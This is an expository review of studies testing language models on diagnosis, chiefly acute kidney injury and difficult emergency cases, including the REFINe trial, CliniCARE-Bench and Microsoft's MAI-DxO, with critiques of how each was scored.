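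## Difficult kidney cases, with and without AI advice

In the REFINe trial, 97 doctors tried to diagnose difficult kidney cases without a list of options to choose from (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*). About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-5. Those doctors gave the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those who worked alone. GPT-5 on its own scored 77.1%.

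### How the trial worked

A team based mainly in Lille, France, ran the trial online between November 2025 and March 2026. Participants worked on a computer or phone and could spread the cases over several sessions. The team randomly assigned 53 participants to the group with AI suggestions and 44 to the control group.

Of the 97 participants, 73 gave nephrology as their specialty. Russ and colleagues had no comparison group of kidney specialists. Eighty-six participants were board-certified doctors and 11 were residents or interns. Almost 90% came from France.

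According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial (REFINe)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the team chose GPT-5 after comparing eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on a pilot set of kidney cases. GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, was the most accurate and the most stable. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the advice might be better now than it was in the trial.

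Each doctor worked through up to ten cases. For each case, they read the description, entered up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Doctors in the control group then moved on to the next case. Those in the AI group saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answer once before the case closed permanently. Because the doctors answered before seeing the suggestions, the researchers could see exactly which answers the suggestions changed.

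The main measure counted an answer as correct if the right disease was among the three diagnoses. It did not penalize extra diagnoses, whereas the strict rule in the Boston study failed any answer with even one superfluous condition. If the 72-year-old woman with vomiting and a raised creatinine had been one of the cases, a doctor who entered dehydration, damaged tubules and a reaction to ibuprofen would have received full credit for dehydration and no penalty for leaving out a blockage.

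### Rewriting published cases

The cases came from "Make Your Diagnosis", a series in the specialist journal *Kidney International*, so GPT-5's training data could have included both the cases and their answers. Two nephrologists on the team, Nans Florens and Aghiles Hamroun, therefore rewrote 245 cases from 2007 to 2025. They changed every sentence and number but kept the clinical logic and the final diagnosis, according to NephJC. The team then drew ten of the rewritten cases at random.

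Rewriting a case makes it much harder for a model to recognise a memorised passage, but some contamination can remain. Doctors often recognise a rare disease by an unusual combination of findings, and a rewrite has to keep that combination for the case to make sense. Suppose the woman's case had appeared in the journal. A rewrite could make her 68 instead of 72, move the pain from her knee to her back and raise her creatinine from 1.6 to 1.7. A model that had learned to connect vomiting, a diuretic and a painkiller with the published answer could still give that answer.

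This is less unfair than it sounds, because a nephrologist who reads the journal could do the same, and much of diagnosis is linking a pattern of findings to a disease. Giving a model the original and rewritten versions of each case would show directly whether it scores lower on the rewritten ones.

Other researchers avoid published cases altogether. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* used 500 test cases that medical experts wrote from scratch. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* used 30 unpublished cases. Both approaches protect against contamination better than rewriting does, but they have drawbacks. An expert who invents a patient starts from the disease and may add only the findings that fit it. Cases that stay secret can come from real patients, but outsiders can't check the answers.

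The bigger limitation is that the REFINe cases are probably unlike most acute kidney injury. Published case reports may overrepresent uncommon, educational or unusually tidy cases, according to *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*. A specialist journal would have little reason to publish a case of dehydration that resolved after a day or two of fluids. The control group's score is consistent with this, since its members were mostly nephrologists and they got barely more than a third of the answers right. The trial therefore measures whether a model can suggest a disease that even a specialist overlooks. A ward doctor with an ordinary case may need different help, such as a reminder to ask about painkillers.

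Ten cases is also a small sample. Drawing them at random from 245 protects against deliberate selection, but a different ten could have produced a noticeably larger or smaller benefit.

### What the suggestions changed

Bentegeac and colleagues report these results, with 95% intervals for the main comparison:

| Who answered | Right diagnosis among up to three | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
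| Doctors without AI | 37.2% (31.6–43.0%) | 33.0% |
| Doctors with AI, final answers | 57.5% (51.3–63.5%) | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% | not given |

The researchers report the benefit as an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, which gives 57.5 ÷ 42.5, or 1.35, in the AI group and 37.2 ÷ 62.8, or 0.59, in the control group. The AI group's odds were therefore 2.3 times as high. Adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases raised the ratio to 2.8, with an interval from 1.5 to 5.2. Some benefit is very likely, but it could be much smaller or larger than the 20 points in the table.

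Many participants stopped early. They completed 556 of a possible 970 case evaluations. Based on the published percentages, about 288 of these came from the control group and 268 from the AI group, an average of 6.5 cases per doctor without AI and 5.1 with it. If the weaker doctors in the AI group had stopped sooner, the comparison would overstate the AI's benefit. But the adjusted odds ratio was even higher, at 3.9, among participants who finished all ten cases, so early departures probably don't explain the result.

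Before they saw any suggestions, doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time, almost 12 percentage points less than the control group. This is harder to explain, because both groups were doing the same task at that stage and random assignment should have made them about equally good at it. After a rough adjustment for each doctor answering several cases, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce.

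The AI group may have contained weaker diagnosticians. Its members had a median of 10 years' experience, compared with 15 in the control group, and it included eight of the 11 residents and interns. If the AI group was weaker, the difference between the final scores understates how much the suggestions helped.

Alternatively, doctors may have put less effort into a first answer when they knew that help was coming. The timing supports this slightly, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took, even though the AI group had an extra step. If so, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within the AI group exaggerates the benefit, since some doctors would have done better if their first answer had been final. The 20-point difference between the groups is the safer estimate under either explanation, because it compares only final answers.

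Even that estimate compares GPT-5 with no help at all, because control doctors received no guideline, textbook or search engine, which a nephrologist with a puzzling patient would normally use. Bentegeac and colleagues give this as one likely reason their result was positive, while an earlier trial on general medical cases found no significant gain over conventional resources. Some control doctors may have looked things up anyway, since they worked online and unsupervised, which would have narrowed the gap. A third group with access to ordinary reference works would have shown how much of the benefit required a language model.

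### Correct suggestions that doctors did not use

Doctors in the AI group revised 47.4% of their answers after seeing the suggestions. In 178 instances, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctor then corrected the answer in 85 of them (47.8%).

These 93 missed corrections account for most of the AI group's remaining errors. If the doctors had adopted every correct suggestion and kept every answer that was already right, they would have reached about 92%. The advice they saw may have been better than GPT-5's overall score of 77.1% implies, since the suggestion was right for 89% of the AI group's roughly 200 wrong first answers. The 77.1% can't come from a single attempt at ten cases, which would give a multiple of 10%, but it would fit 189 correct diagnoses on the full set of 245 rewritten cases.

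The scoring makes the doctors' reluctance more surprising, because a participant who cared only about the score would have copied GPT-5's suggestions every time. Doctors could enter three diagnoses, so anyone with a free space could have added GPT-5's suggestion without removing one of their own. Many spaces were probably free or easy to give up, because second and third diagnoses raised the control group's score by only about four points.

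Doctors who treat patients have good reasons not to behave like that, and may have brought the same habits to the trial. Bentegeac and colleagues call the result a "failure of uptake" and link it to interviews in which physicians described checking AI output against their own reasoning. This is usually sound practice, but it fails when the doctor's own reasoning is the problem, for instance when a disease is so rare that the doctor doesn't know which findings would support it.

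The trial also gave the doctors little to check. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, they saw only the suggested diagnosis, without coaching or further information. Suppose a doctor believes that the 72-year-old woman is dehydrated, and the suggested diagnosis is inflammation of the kidney's filters. The name alone gives the doctor no reason to change their mind, but a note that her urine contained misshapen red cells would, because the doctor could look at the result again and judge whether the explanation fitted.

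Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that hospitals may gain as much from better presentation and training as from a better model. The claim about presentation is plausible but untested, because every doctor in the AI group saw the same kind of display. Researchers could test it by randomising doctors to see a diagnosis either alone or with the findings for and against it. They would have to include enough wrong suggestions, since a persuasive explanation can also make a mistake more convincing. In NephJC's *REFINe*, a visual summary of the trial, Milagros Flores writes that the next step is to find out whether clinicians can recognise when AI improves their reasoning and can learn to challenge its advice.

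### How often bad suggestions did harm

The trial looks reassuring about the opposite risk, that a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because of a model's wrong suggestion. This happened with one of the 69 answers that were initially correct, or about 1.5%.

But those 69 appear to be all of the AI group's correct first answers, and most of them may have come with a correct suggestion that could do no harm. The rate that matters is how often doctors gave up a correct answer when the suggestion was wrong, and the article does not report how many times they faced that choice. The other figures permit two rough estimates:

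| If GPT-5's suggestions were right | Correct first answers followed by a wrong suggestion | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 77% of the time | About 40 | 1 |
| 90% of the time | About 5 | 1 |

One spoiled answer in 40 would be a very good result, while one in five would be worrying. The second row seems more likely, because the first would require doctors to have done far better on exactly the cases that GPT-5 got wrong. With only ten cases, that could have happened, for instance if GPT-5 misread an image that nephrologists find easy. Either way, doctors received bad advice too few times to show that they reliably resist it.

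The trial also could not measure how a wrong suggestion affects a doctor who already has the wrong diagnosis. The doctor may become more confident of having considered the possibilities, and stop looking. The score would stay the same, but a real patient might wait longer for the right test.

### Confidence and experience

Doctors were slightly more confident after seeing the AI's suggestions, with a median rating of 7 out of 10, compared with 6 in the control group. Some increase was appropriate because their answers were better. But more than 40% of their answers were still wrong, so a doctor's confidence would have been a poor guide to whether a case needed a second opinion.

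Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant evidence that the benefit depended on experience, specialty, certification or how often a doctor already used language models. About 39% of the participants had never used one. If the pattern held in larger trials, a hospital could offer the same tool to everyone rather than only to junior staff.

The evidence for that is thin. Only 11 participants were residents or interns, and 24 worked outside nephrology, so the trial could easily have missed a large difference between them and the specialists. The researchers warn against reading the result as proof of equal benefit. Most participants were also nephrologists, unlike the people who might need the advice most, such as a junior doctor on a night shift with no nephrologist to call.

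### Diagnoses with several parts

REFINe gave doctors three chances to name one disease, but many kidney patients have more than one condition. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Wie Sprachmodelle bei komplexeren nephrologischen Diagnosen abschneiden* (2026) describes a study of this problem presented at the annual congress of the German Society of Nephrology. Current language models diagnosed published kidney cases with high accuracy, but clear differences emerged when a diagnosis had several components.

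A diagnosis that leaves out one component can mislead a doctor. Suppose instead that the woman has an inflammatory reaction to ibuprofen, is dehydrated, and has kidneys already damaged by years of diabetes. If a model names only the drug reaction, its answer is correct as to that component and useful, since stopping the ibuprofen will help. But a doctor who doesn't know about the older damage will expect her creatinine to return to normal. When it stays high, the doctor may order further tests or treatment for a reaction that has already settled.

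As with the select-all questions in Boston, the score depends heavily on whether researchers give partial credit. If a model identifies each of three components 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the full diagnosis right only 73% of the time.

Free-text answers are hard to grade even when there is only one disease. According to *Conditional Perplexity Scoring*, whether an answer counts as correct can depend on how synonyms are treated and how much detail is required. One reviewer might give full marks for "drug-induced kidney inflammation", while another wants the drug named as well. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the wording of the answers is set in advance, so accuracies from two free-text studies are harder to compare than two multiple-choice scores.

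Some researchers score the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) had four models work through kidney cases in stages, and four nephrologists graded nine steps of the reasoning blind. All the models were weaker at differential diagnosis and planning than at other steps. The Boston researchers found the same weakness in differential diagnosis on general cases, so the weakness appears to extend to kidney medicine.

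REFINe's better results are consistent with this. GPT-5 received each case as a finished description and needed to include only one right disease. That task is closer to the final-diagnosis questions in Boston than to the early lists. A model could do well in REFINe and still leave out conditions that a doctor should check at the start.

### What a written case still supplies

GPT-5 named the right disease in about three-quarters of the rewritten cases without being given answer options. This is strong evidence that its knowledge of kidney disease goes beyond the recall that the Marburg questions mostly tested.

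Its score of 77.1% is lower than the 87.6% that Kitano and colleagues recorded for GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions for Japanese kidney specialists. The lack of answer options may explain part of the difference, but the REFINe cases may also have been harder. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a model the same cases with and without answer options.

The open format also changes the comparison with people. Nephrologists know the guideline thresholds, so a model can't beat them just by recalling those. In REFINe, the model outscored them on diseases that a specialist may see once in a career or never. It has an advantage there because it was trained on thousands of published cases, while a nephrologist who mostly treats dialysis patients has had no comparable practice.

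But in this format, the person who wrote the case has already done the earlier work of diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that their descriptions contain information selected around a single diagnosis, without the gaps and irrelevant detail of real clinical data. The writer knows the answer and includes the findings that lead to it. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring* notes that the wording may also hint at the diagnosis. People don't submit routine cases to a series called "Make Your Diagnosis", so a model doesn't have to work out whether there is anything unusual to find.

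The woman's own doctor had to ask about the ibuprofen, but a published version of her case would probably mention it in the first few lines, along with the vomiting and the diuretic. The published version would leave out her sister's gallstones and the rash she had in 2019.

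## Tests on the records of real patients

A hospital record would include irrelevant details, such as a sister's gallstones or an old rash, and it might lack the earlier creatinine value that a doctor needs. Researchers have rarely tested language models on AKI using records like this. A few have tested whether models can detect or predict AKI, but hardly any have tested whether a model can name the cause, which determines the treatment.

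### Finding AKI in intensive care records

In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the diagnosis itself. They gave 16 AI systems the records of 30 intensive care patients and asked whether each patient developed AKI within 48 hours after a CT scan. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a large anonymised database from one American teaching hospital. Each system combined a language model with software for searching the record, running calculations and looking up guidelines, including KDIGO's.

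The question specified the baseline creatinine as the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission or, failing that, the value on admission. The systems then had to apply KDIGO's creatinine thresholds to the values after the scan.

A system could answer yes, no, missing data, or medically ambiguous. If a patient's only creatinine value after the scan was normal, the right answer was missing data, because a later value might have been higher. The case of a patient on long-term dialysis was medically ambiguous, because dialysis clears creatinine from the blood and the usual thresholds no longer apply.

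The systems averaged 77% on these 30 patients:

| Correct out of 30 | Systems |
|---|---|
| 28 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 27 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 25 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 24 | GPT-5.4-mini, MiniMax M3 |
| 23 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| 22 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 20 | GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code |
| 18 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus |

The much older Marburg models averaged 90% on questions about the same guideline. These newer systems could consult the guideline, but scored 13 points lower when they had to find the values themselves and judge whether those values were sufficient. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but applying a threshold to a real record seems to be harder than knowing the threshold.

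The ranking is unreliable because there were so few patients. The 95% interval runs from 78% to 99% for the best system and from 41% to 77% for the two weakest. GPT-5.6 Luna came first on AKI but twelfth across the benchmark's 750 cases, which cover 25 kinds of question.

Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, because language models produced most of it. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every case using detailed criteria that the tested systems did not see, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. Clinicians reviewed a sample from the whole benchmark and agreed with 64 of 70 verdicts. If the key were wrong that often on AKI cases, a perfect system would score only about 91%. The clinicians read the three models' reports rather than the records, so they could easily have missed anything all three models overlooked.

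The criteria can also produce odd results. Suppose the 72-year-old woman's creatinine had been 0.9 six months before she went to intensive care, 1.6 on admission, and 1.5 after a CT scan. Under the benchmark's rule, she developed AKI after the scan, because 1.5 is well above her baseline. But the injury came before the scan and her kidneys were already recovering, so a doctor could reasonably answer that she did not develop AKI after it.

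### Answering when the record cannot settle the question

Across the full benchmark, when the record could not settle a question, the systems gave a definite yes or no in 21–55% of cases, depending on the system. The opposite error, declining to answer when the record was sufficient, occurred in only 7–17% of cases.

Chatrath and colleagues describe a patient with cirrhosis who had become confused and had fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had sampled the fluid, so nobody could know whether it was infected. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them ruled out infection. A model could make the same mistake with AKI by ruling it out on the basis of one normal creatinine value, measured before the level had time to rise.

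The systems also reached some correct answers through unacceptable shortcuts, such as relying on a billing code alone. When the researchers stopped counting these answers as correct, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smallest for GPT-5.5.

No doctors answered the same questions for comparison. The benchmark also didn't test whether the systems could identify the cause of AKI. The systems were told to describe any injury as following the scan, not as resulting from the contrast agent, so a system could get all 30 patients right without considering dehydration, drugs or a blockage.

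Other AKI studies use patient records for tasks less like diagnosis. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a language model has to separate hospital admissions with AKI from those without, using a table of up to 321 features. The table gives blood results only as low, normal, high or unknown. A rise in creatinine from 0.6 to 0.9 mg/dL can be enough to diagnose AKI, but both values could appear as "normal".

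Sharabiani, Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI exceeds clinical experts in predicting acute kidney injury*, used a language model to convert the text of children's records into numbers, from which they predicted AKI after heart surgery. Like the older risk programs for AKI, their method predicts the condition without identifying its cause.

### The older study behind the Marburg warning

Russ and colleagues based their warning about clinical decisions on the 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, which tested only variants of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. None of the 13 models in the Marburg study came from Meta.

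The Technical University of Munich, where the team worked, described the study in a press release (Hellmich, 2024, *Diagnose-Fähigkeiten von Large Language Models getestet*). The researchers used the anonymised records of 2,400 people who had come to an American emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have one of four conditions. The models had to decide which examinations and tests to request, use the results to choose the next step, and then give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

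No model consistently requested all the necessary examinations. The models often failed to follow treatment guidelines, and some of the tests they ordered would have seriously harmed real patients. Their diagnoses became less accurate as they received more information.

The order of that information and trivial changes in wording, such as asking for the "main", "primary" or "final" diagnosis, also affected the diagnosis. On a subset of the cases, four doctors were right 89% of the time and the best model 73%. One model recognised only 13% of cases of gallbladder inflammation.

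The team left out ChatGPT and Google's models, partly because the provider of the records did not allow researchers to use them with those systems. Daniel Rückert, who led the group, said at the time that a language model might well become better suited to the task in the foreseeable future. The group released its test environment so that others could test this.

The results justified caution about Llama 2 in 2024, but they only weakly support a statement about models in 2026. Chatrath and colleagues also point out that the original study did not settle how newer systems perform. The Marburg team could have made a stronger case with tests of the models it used.

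### Marburg models on real admission notes

A later study of real records, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), tested five models with the same names as models in the Marburg study. These were GPT-4o, o3-mini, o3-mini-high, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. The study also tested two versions of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers queried the models in February and March 2025, shortly before the Marburg congress.

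The records came from ten Chinese hospitals and covered 14 groups of specialties, one of which combined kidney medicine and urology. For each of 47 patients, the models received an English translation of the admission note with the diagnosis removed. They had to write as specific and complete a diagnosis as possible.

The best two models, DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot, were right for 30 patients, or 64%. The five models that were also in the Marburg study had scored 93% or 100% there, and none of them did better than 64% here. Yang and colleagues also asked questions about the patients' discharge summaries, which allows a comparison of several tasks for one model:

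| Task for DeepSeek R1 | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Finding facts in a discharge summary | 97.7% |
| Marburg questions on AKI | 93% |
| Drawing inferences from a discharge summary | 85% |
| Summarising a discharge summary | 83.5% |
| Diagnosing from an admission note | 64% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that the Marburg scores overstate how well the same models diagnose. But the scores may have dropped because the patients had all kinds of diseases, because the models had no answer options, or because a partly correct diagnosis may have counted as wrong. The best score is also uncertain, since with 47 patients its 95% interval runs from about 49% to 77%.

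The answer key was the doctors' own admission diagnosis, checked by two physicians in the specialty who did not see what happened later. A model that named a disease the doctors discovered a week afterwards would have been marked wrong. The study also did not score doctors separately, so it can't show whether another physician reading the same notes would have done better than 64%.

### A reasoning model and two doctors in the emergency department

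In a paper in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with two attending physicians on the records of 76 real emergency patients. The German medical site DocCheck reports that the model and the doctors worked from the same unstructured data at a large university hospital in Boston, and that the graders did not know which answers came from the model.

The model and the doctors assessed each patient at three points. At triage, they had only the main complaint, the vital signs and a nurse's note. The next point came after a doctor had seen the patient and the first blood results were back, and the last came at admission, when the full set of findings was available. Allen Li, who published a critique as allenlimd in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, gives these rates of correct diagnosis for the first and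 last points:

| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, where it correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the first physician and 13 more than the second. At admission, it led the first physician by two patients and the second by nine.

The numbers are small, and if the answers were independent, the model's lead of nine patients over the better physician at triage would have a margin of error of about 12 patients either way. A paired analysis might narrow that margin, because the model and both physicians assessed the same patients, but the better physician may still have been as good as the model. The evidence of a real difference between the model and the other physician is stronger.

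### Why the early results seem to conflict

The result that a model beat doctors when the least information was available seems to contradict Rao and colleagues' finding that language models do worst early in a case, and Succi's view that doctors handle limited information better than language models do.

The two studies agree more than it appears, because o1 also did worst at the start. Its success rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between triage and admission, while the physicians' rates rose by 24 and 20 points from a lower starting level. Rao and colleagues had no doctors' scores, but Brodeur and colleagues showed that doctors who read the same few lines also struggle, and that they may improve more than the model as they get more information.

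The scoring accounts for much of the remaining difference. The strict rule for the textbook cases required a perfect list, whereas one correct diagnosis was enough in the emergency study.

The models also differed, but this probably matters less than the difference in scoring, since even the best models in the textbook study had trouble with the early lists.

The emergency results therefore undermine the claim that doctors are better at this stage, but they do not show that a model's early list of diagnoses is complete. Another experiment in the *Science* paper came closer to testing completeness by checking whether lists included diagnoses too dangerous to miss. According to Li, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, did not do significantly better on this test than physicians, residents or GPT-4. This result would matter more than the triage score to a hospital that wanted a safety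 check on its doctors' first impressions.

The doctors in the triage comparison also had to commit to a diagnosis from a written note, without seeing the patient or asking questions, which is unusual for doctors.

### Points for listing everything

The most widely quoted result in the *Science* paper comes from a different experiment, which used written cases about managing patients. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. Li, whose critique also appeared as an online letter to *Science*, argues that the scoring explains much of this gap.

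The scoring scheme worked like a checklist. One question about unexplained weight loss offered 19 points across 22 items, with no deduction for wrong or unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford enough food. A doctor who named the five tests most likely to find the cause would score far below a model that listed 25.

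Li found a similar problem in another experiment, where o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The list, which included a bone marrow biopsy and consultations with four kinds of specialist, still counted as "helpful", one step below full marks.

This is a serious objection to the 89% and 34% figures. In a hospital, unnecessary tests cost money, delay other patients and can cause complications, so a score with no penalty for them does not measure good management. The objection does not show how large the real gap is, but researchers could measure it by rescoring the same answers with a penalty for unjustified tests, or by limiting both the model and the doctors to a fixed number of requests.

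The doctors' scores also came from an earlier publication that used different graders. Li points out that five of the paper's six experiments used such historical comparisons, so part of any gap could come from differences in who took part or how strictly the graders marked the answers.

Li is less convincing on the emergency study. He suggests that rewarding long lists helped o1 most at triage, but he describes the triage figures as measuring how often the correct diagnosis came first. If that is right, a longer list could not have helped. His suggestion would make sense only if the graders also gave credit for a correct diagnosis further down the list, as they did in the paper's test on published cases. In that test, o1-preview's first diagnosis was right in 66.3% of cases, and one of its first ten was right in 81.2%.

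He also describes o1 and the doctors as equivalent at admission. That fits the first physician, who was two patients behind o1, although the lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove they were equal. The second physician was still 12 percentage points behind, about as far as the first had been at triage, so the description does not fit that result.

Brodeur and colleagues' conclusions were more cautious than the headlines. As Li acknowledges, they warned that existing tests may overstate how well models handle the messy data of ordinary clinical work, and they reported that the model's gains did not appear on every measure.

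### How often doctors get the first diagnosis right

*Evaluation of Online Large Language Models as Decision Support* (Henn, Feodorovici and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how difficult such patients are for anyone. The researchers wrote 100 short case descriptions from the records of people with abdominal pain at University Hospital Bonn and showed them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, eight specialist surgeons and 14 final-year medical students. The records were not public, so the models could not have learned the answers in advance.

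| Group | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis in the first three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 66% |
| Specialist surgeons | 44% | 66% |
| Medical students | 39% | 61% |

These medians are far below the 89% that doctors scored on abdominal pain cases in Hager and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that every patient in the older study had one of four conditions, while the Bonn patients could have any condition or no specific diagnosis. All the Bonn groups named a specific disease more often than the final diagnoses justified.

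One model got the first diagnosis right 44% of the time, but specialists did no better, so the low score alone does not show that the model is more dangerous than a doctor. The same caution applies to the 64% in the Chinese study and the 77% on AKI in intensive care, because neither has a doctors' score to compare it with.

The Bonn team also compared how well GPT-4o and the surgeons identified patients who needed surgery within 24 hours. GPT-4o identified essentially all 51 urgent patients, but wrongly flagged about 23 of the other 49. The surgeons missed about seven urgent patients and wrongly flagged about 18 others. Many doctors would accept five extra false alarms to find seven more urgent patients during a first check in a crowded emergency department, but a department short of scanners or surgeons might not.

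### The work that clinicians had already done

In all of these tests, people had done part of the diagnosis before the model began. For the Chinese admission notes, hospital staff had selected and written down the patient's complaint, medical history, physical examination and test results. Yang and colleagues also excluded cases with an unreliable history or a diagnosis that depended on looking directly at a scan, and they removed three notes as too ambiguous. The remaining notes were tidier than the information many doctors work with.

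Even for the sparse triage notes in Boston, a nurse had spoken to the patient and decided what to record. If the woman with AKI had told the nurse only that she felt dizzy, the note might not have mentioned three days of vomiting, and both the model and the doctors would have started from the wrong complaint. Researchers can find out whether a model would have asked about vomiting only by letting it question a real or simulated patient.

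Letting a model request tests from an old record solves only part of the problem, because the record contains a result only if a doctor ordered the test at the time. If nobody scanned the woman's kidneys, a model that rightly requested an ultrasound would get no result, and its score would not reflect the good decision. The model's requests also cannot change what happened to the patient, so nobody learns whether an earlier scan would have helped.

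Doctors' omissions can also end up in the answer key, as with the US veterans' missing diagnosis codes. Researchers can avoid this by starting from the blood results. *Underdocumentation of laboratory-defined acute kidney injury in internal medicine wards* identified AKI from creatinine values, then searched the notes for any sign that the ward team had recognised it. The diagnosis itself, a remark that kidney function was suddenly worsening, or a treatment plan aimed at the change all counted as recognition.

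*#NephMadness 2026* (Evans and Yelamanchi, 2026), a review for a kidney journal's blog, describes software that reads clinical text as limited by "the noise of human documentation and the silence of its absence". A model can learn to ignore noise, such as a diagnosis that one doctor copied from another's old note, but it cannot recover an answer that nobody wrote down.

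## Simulated consultations and use by patients and clinicians

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO starts each case with two or three sentences about a patient and has to request everything else. In the tests on written cases and old hospital records, doctors and nurses had already gathered this information. But MAI-DxO's patients are simulated, and nobody acts on its answers. Patients and clinicians who use a model may leave out an important symptom, ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and researchers can measure this only by observing them.

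### How MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe MAI-DxO and SDBench, the test they built for it, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. SDBench turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. At each step, a doctor or an AI system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

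A language model called the Gatekeeper has the complete case file and reveals a finding only when the test-taker specifically asks for it. For example, it gives a scan result only if the test-taker orders that scan.

In early trials, doctors and models often asked for tests that the original patient never had. The Gatekeeper at first replied that these results were not available, which revealed that the request was off track. It now invents a result that fits the rest of the case, which old hospital records can't provide. If the 72-year-old woman with AKI were one of the patients and nobody had scanned her kidneys, a request for an ultrasound would still produce a plausible scan report.

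The Gatekeeper also has access to the final diagnosis, so an invented result could reveal it. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses to check for this. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO is not a new language model. It is a set of instructions that makes an existing model play a panel of five doctors:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities;
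- one picks up to three tests that would best separate them;
- one argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it;
- one objects to expensive tests that would add little;
- one checks that the requests are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues give the example of a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The tests cost $3,431. With MAI-DxO's instructions, the system considered poisons in the hospital from the first round and asked about hand sanitiser. The man admitted drinking it, and after a few targeted tests the total cost was $795. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't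 show how often the method helps. But it resembles the case of the woman with AKI, in which a question about non-prescription drugs revealed something that no scan would have shown.

Another language model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning that any missing detail would leave the treatment largely unchanged. Physicians checked 112 of these scores and disagreed with five, mostly because they thought the scores were too low.

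### MAI-DxO's scores and the doctors it faced

The first version of the study appeared in 2025. *Science* published an updated one on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The new version adds a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

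| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

For the 2025 version, the team recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same Gatekeeper and could order as many tests as they liked, but they could not use search engines, language models or any other online source. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and got 20% of the cases right. The best physician got 41% right.

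Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such conditions remove the complexity of real practice, in part because the doctors had no textbooks. Nori and colleagues had banned references because the journal's cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. The 2026 results largely settle the argument. References were associated with a gain of 14 percentage points, but a gap of 47 points remained.

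A generalist would normally refer patients like these to a specialist, but Microsoft did not test any specialists or teams. That makes the comparison on the hard cases lopsided, though it may not explain the whole gap. In the REFINe trial, GPT-5 also outscored a group of doctors, mostly nephrologists, on nephrology cases.

The emergency cases are more informative about AKI because most AKI is not rare or mysterious. The doctors came closer on these cases, but MAI-DxO still led by 33 points. Its lead on the journal cases might also not carry over to ordinary patients, because none of the people in those cases turned out to be healthy or to have something harmless. A system that always suspected serious disease would therefore not be penalized. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms.

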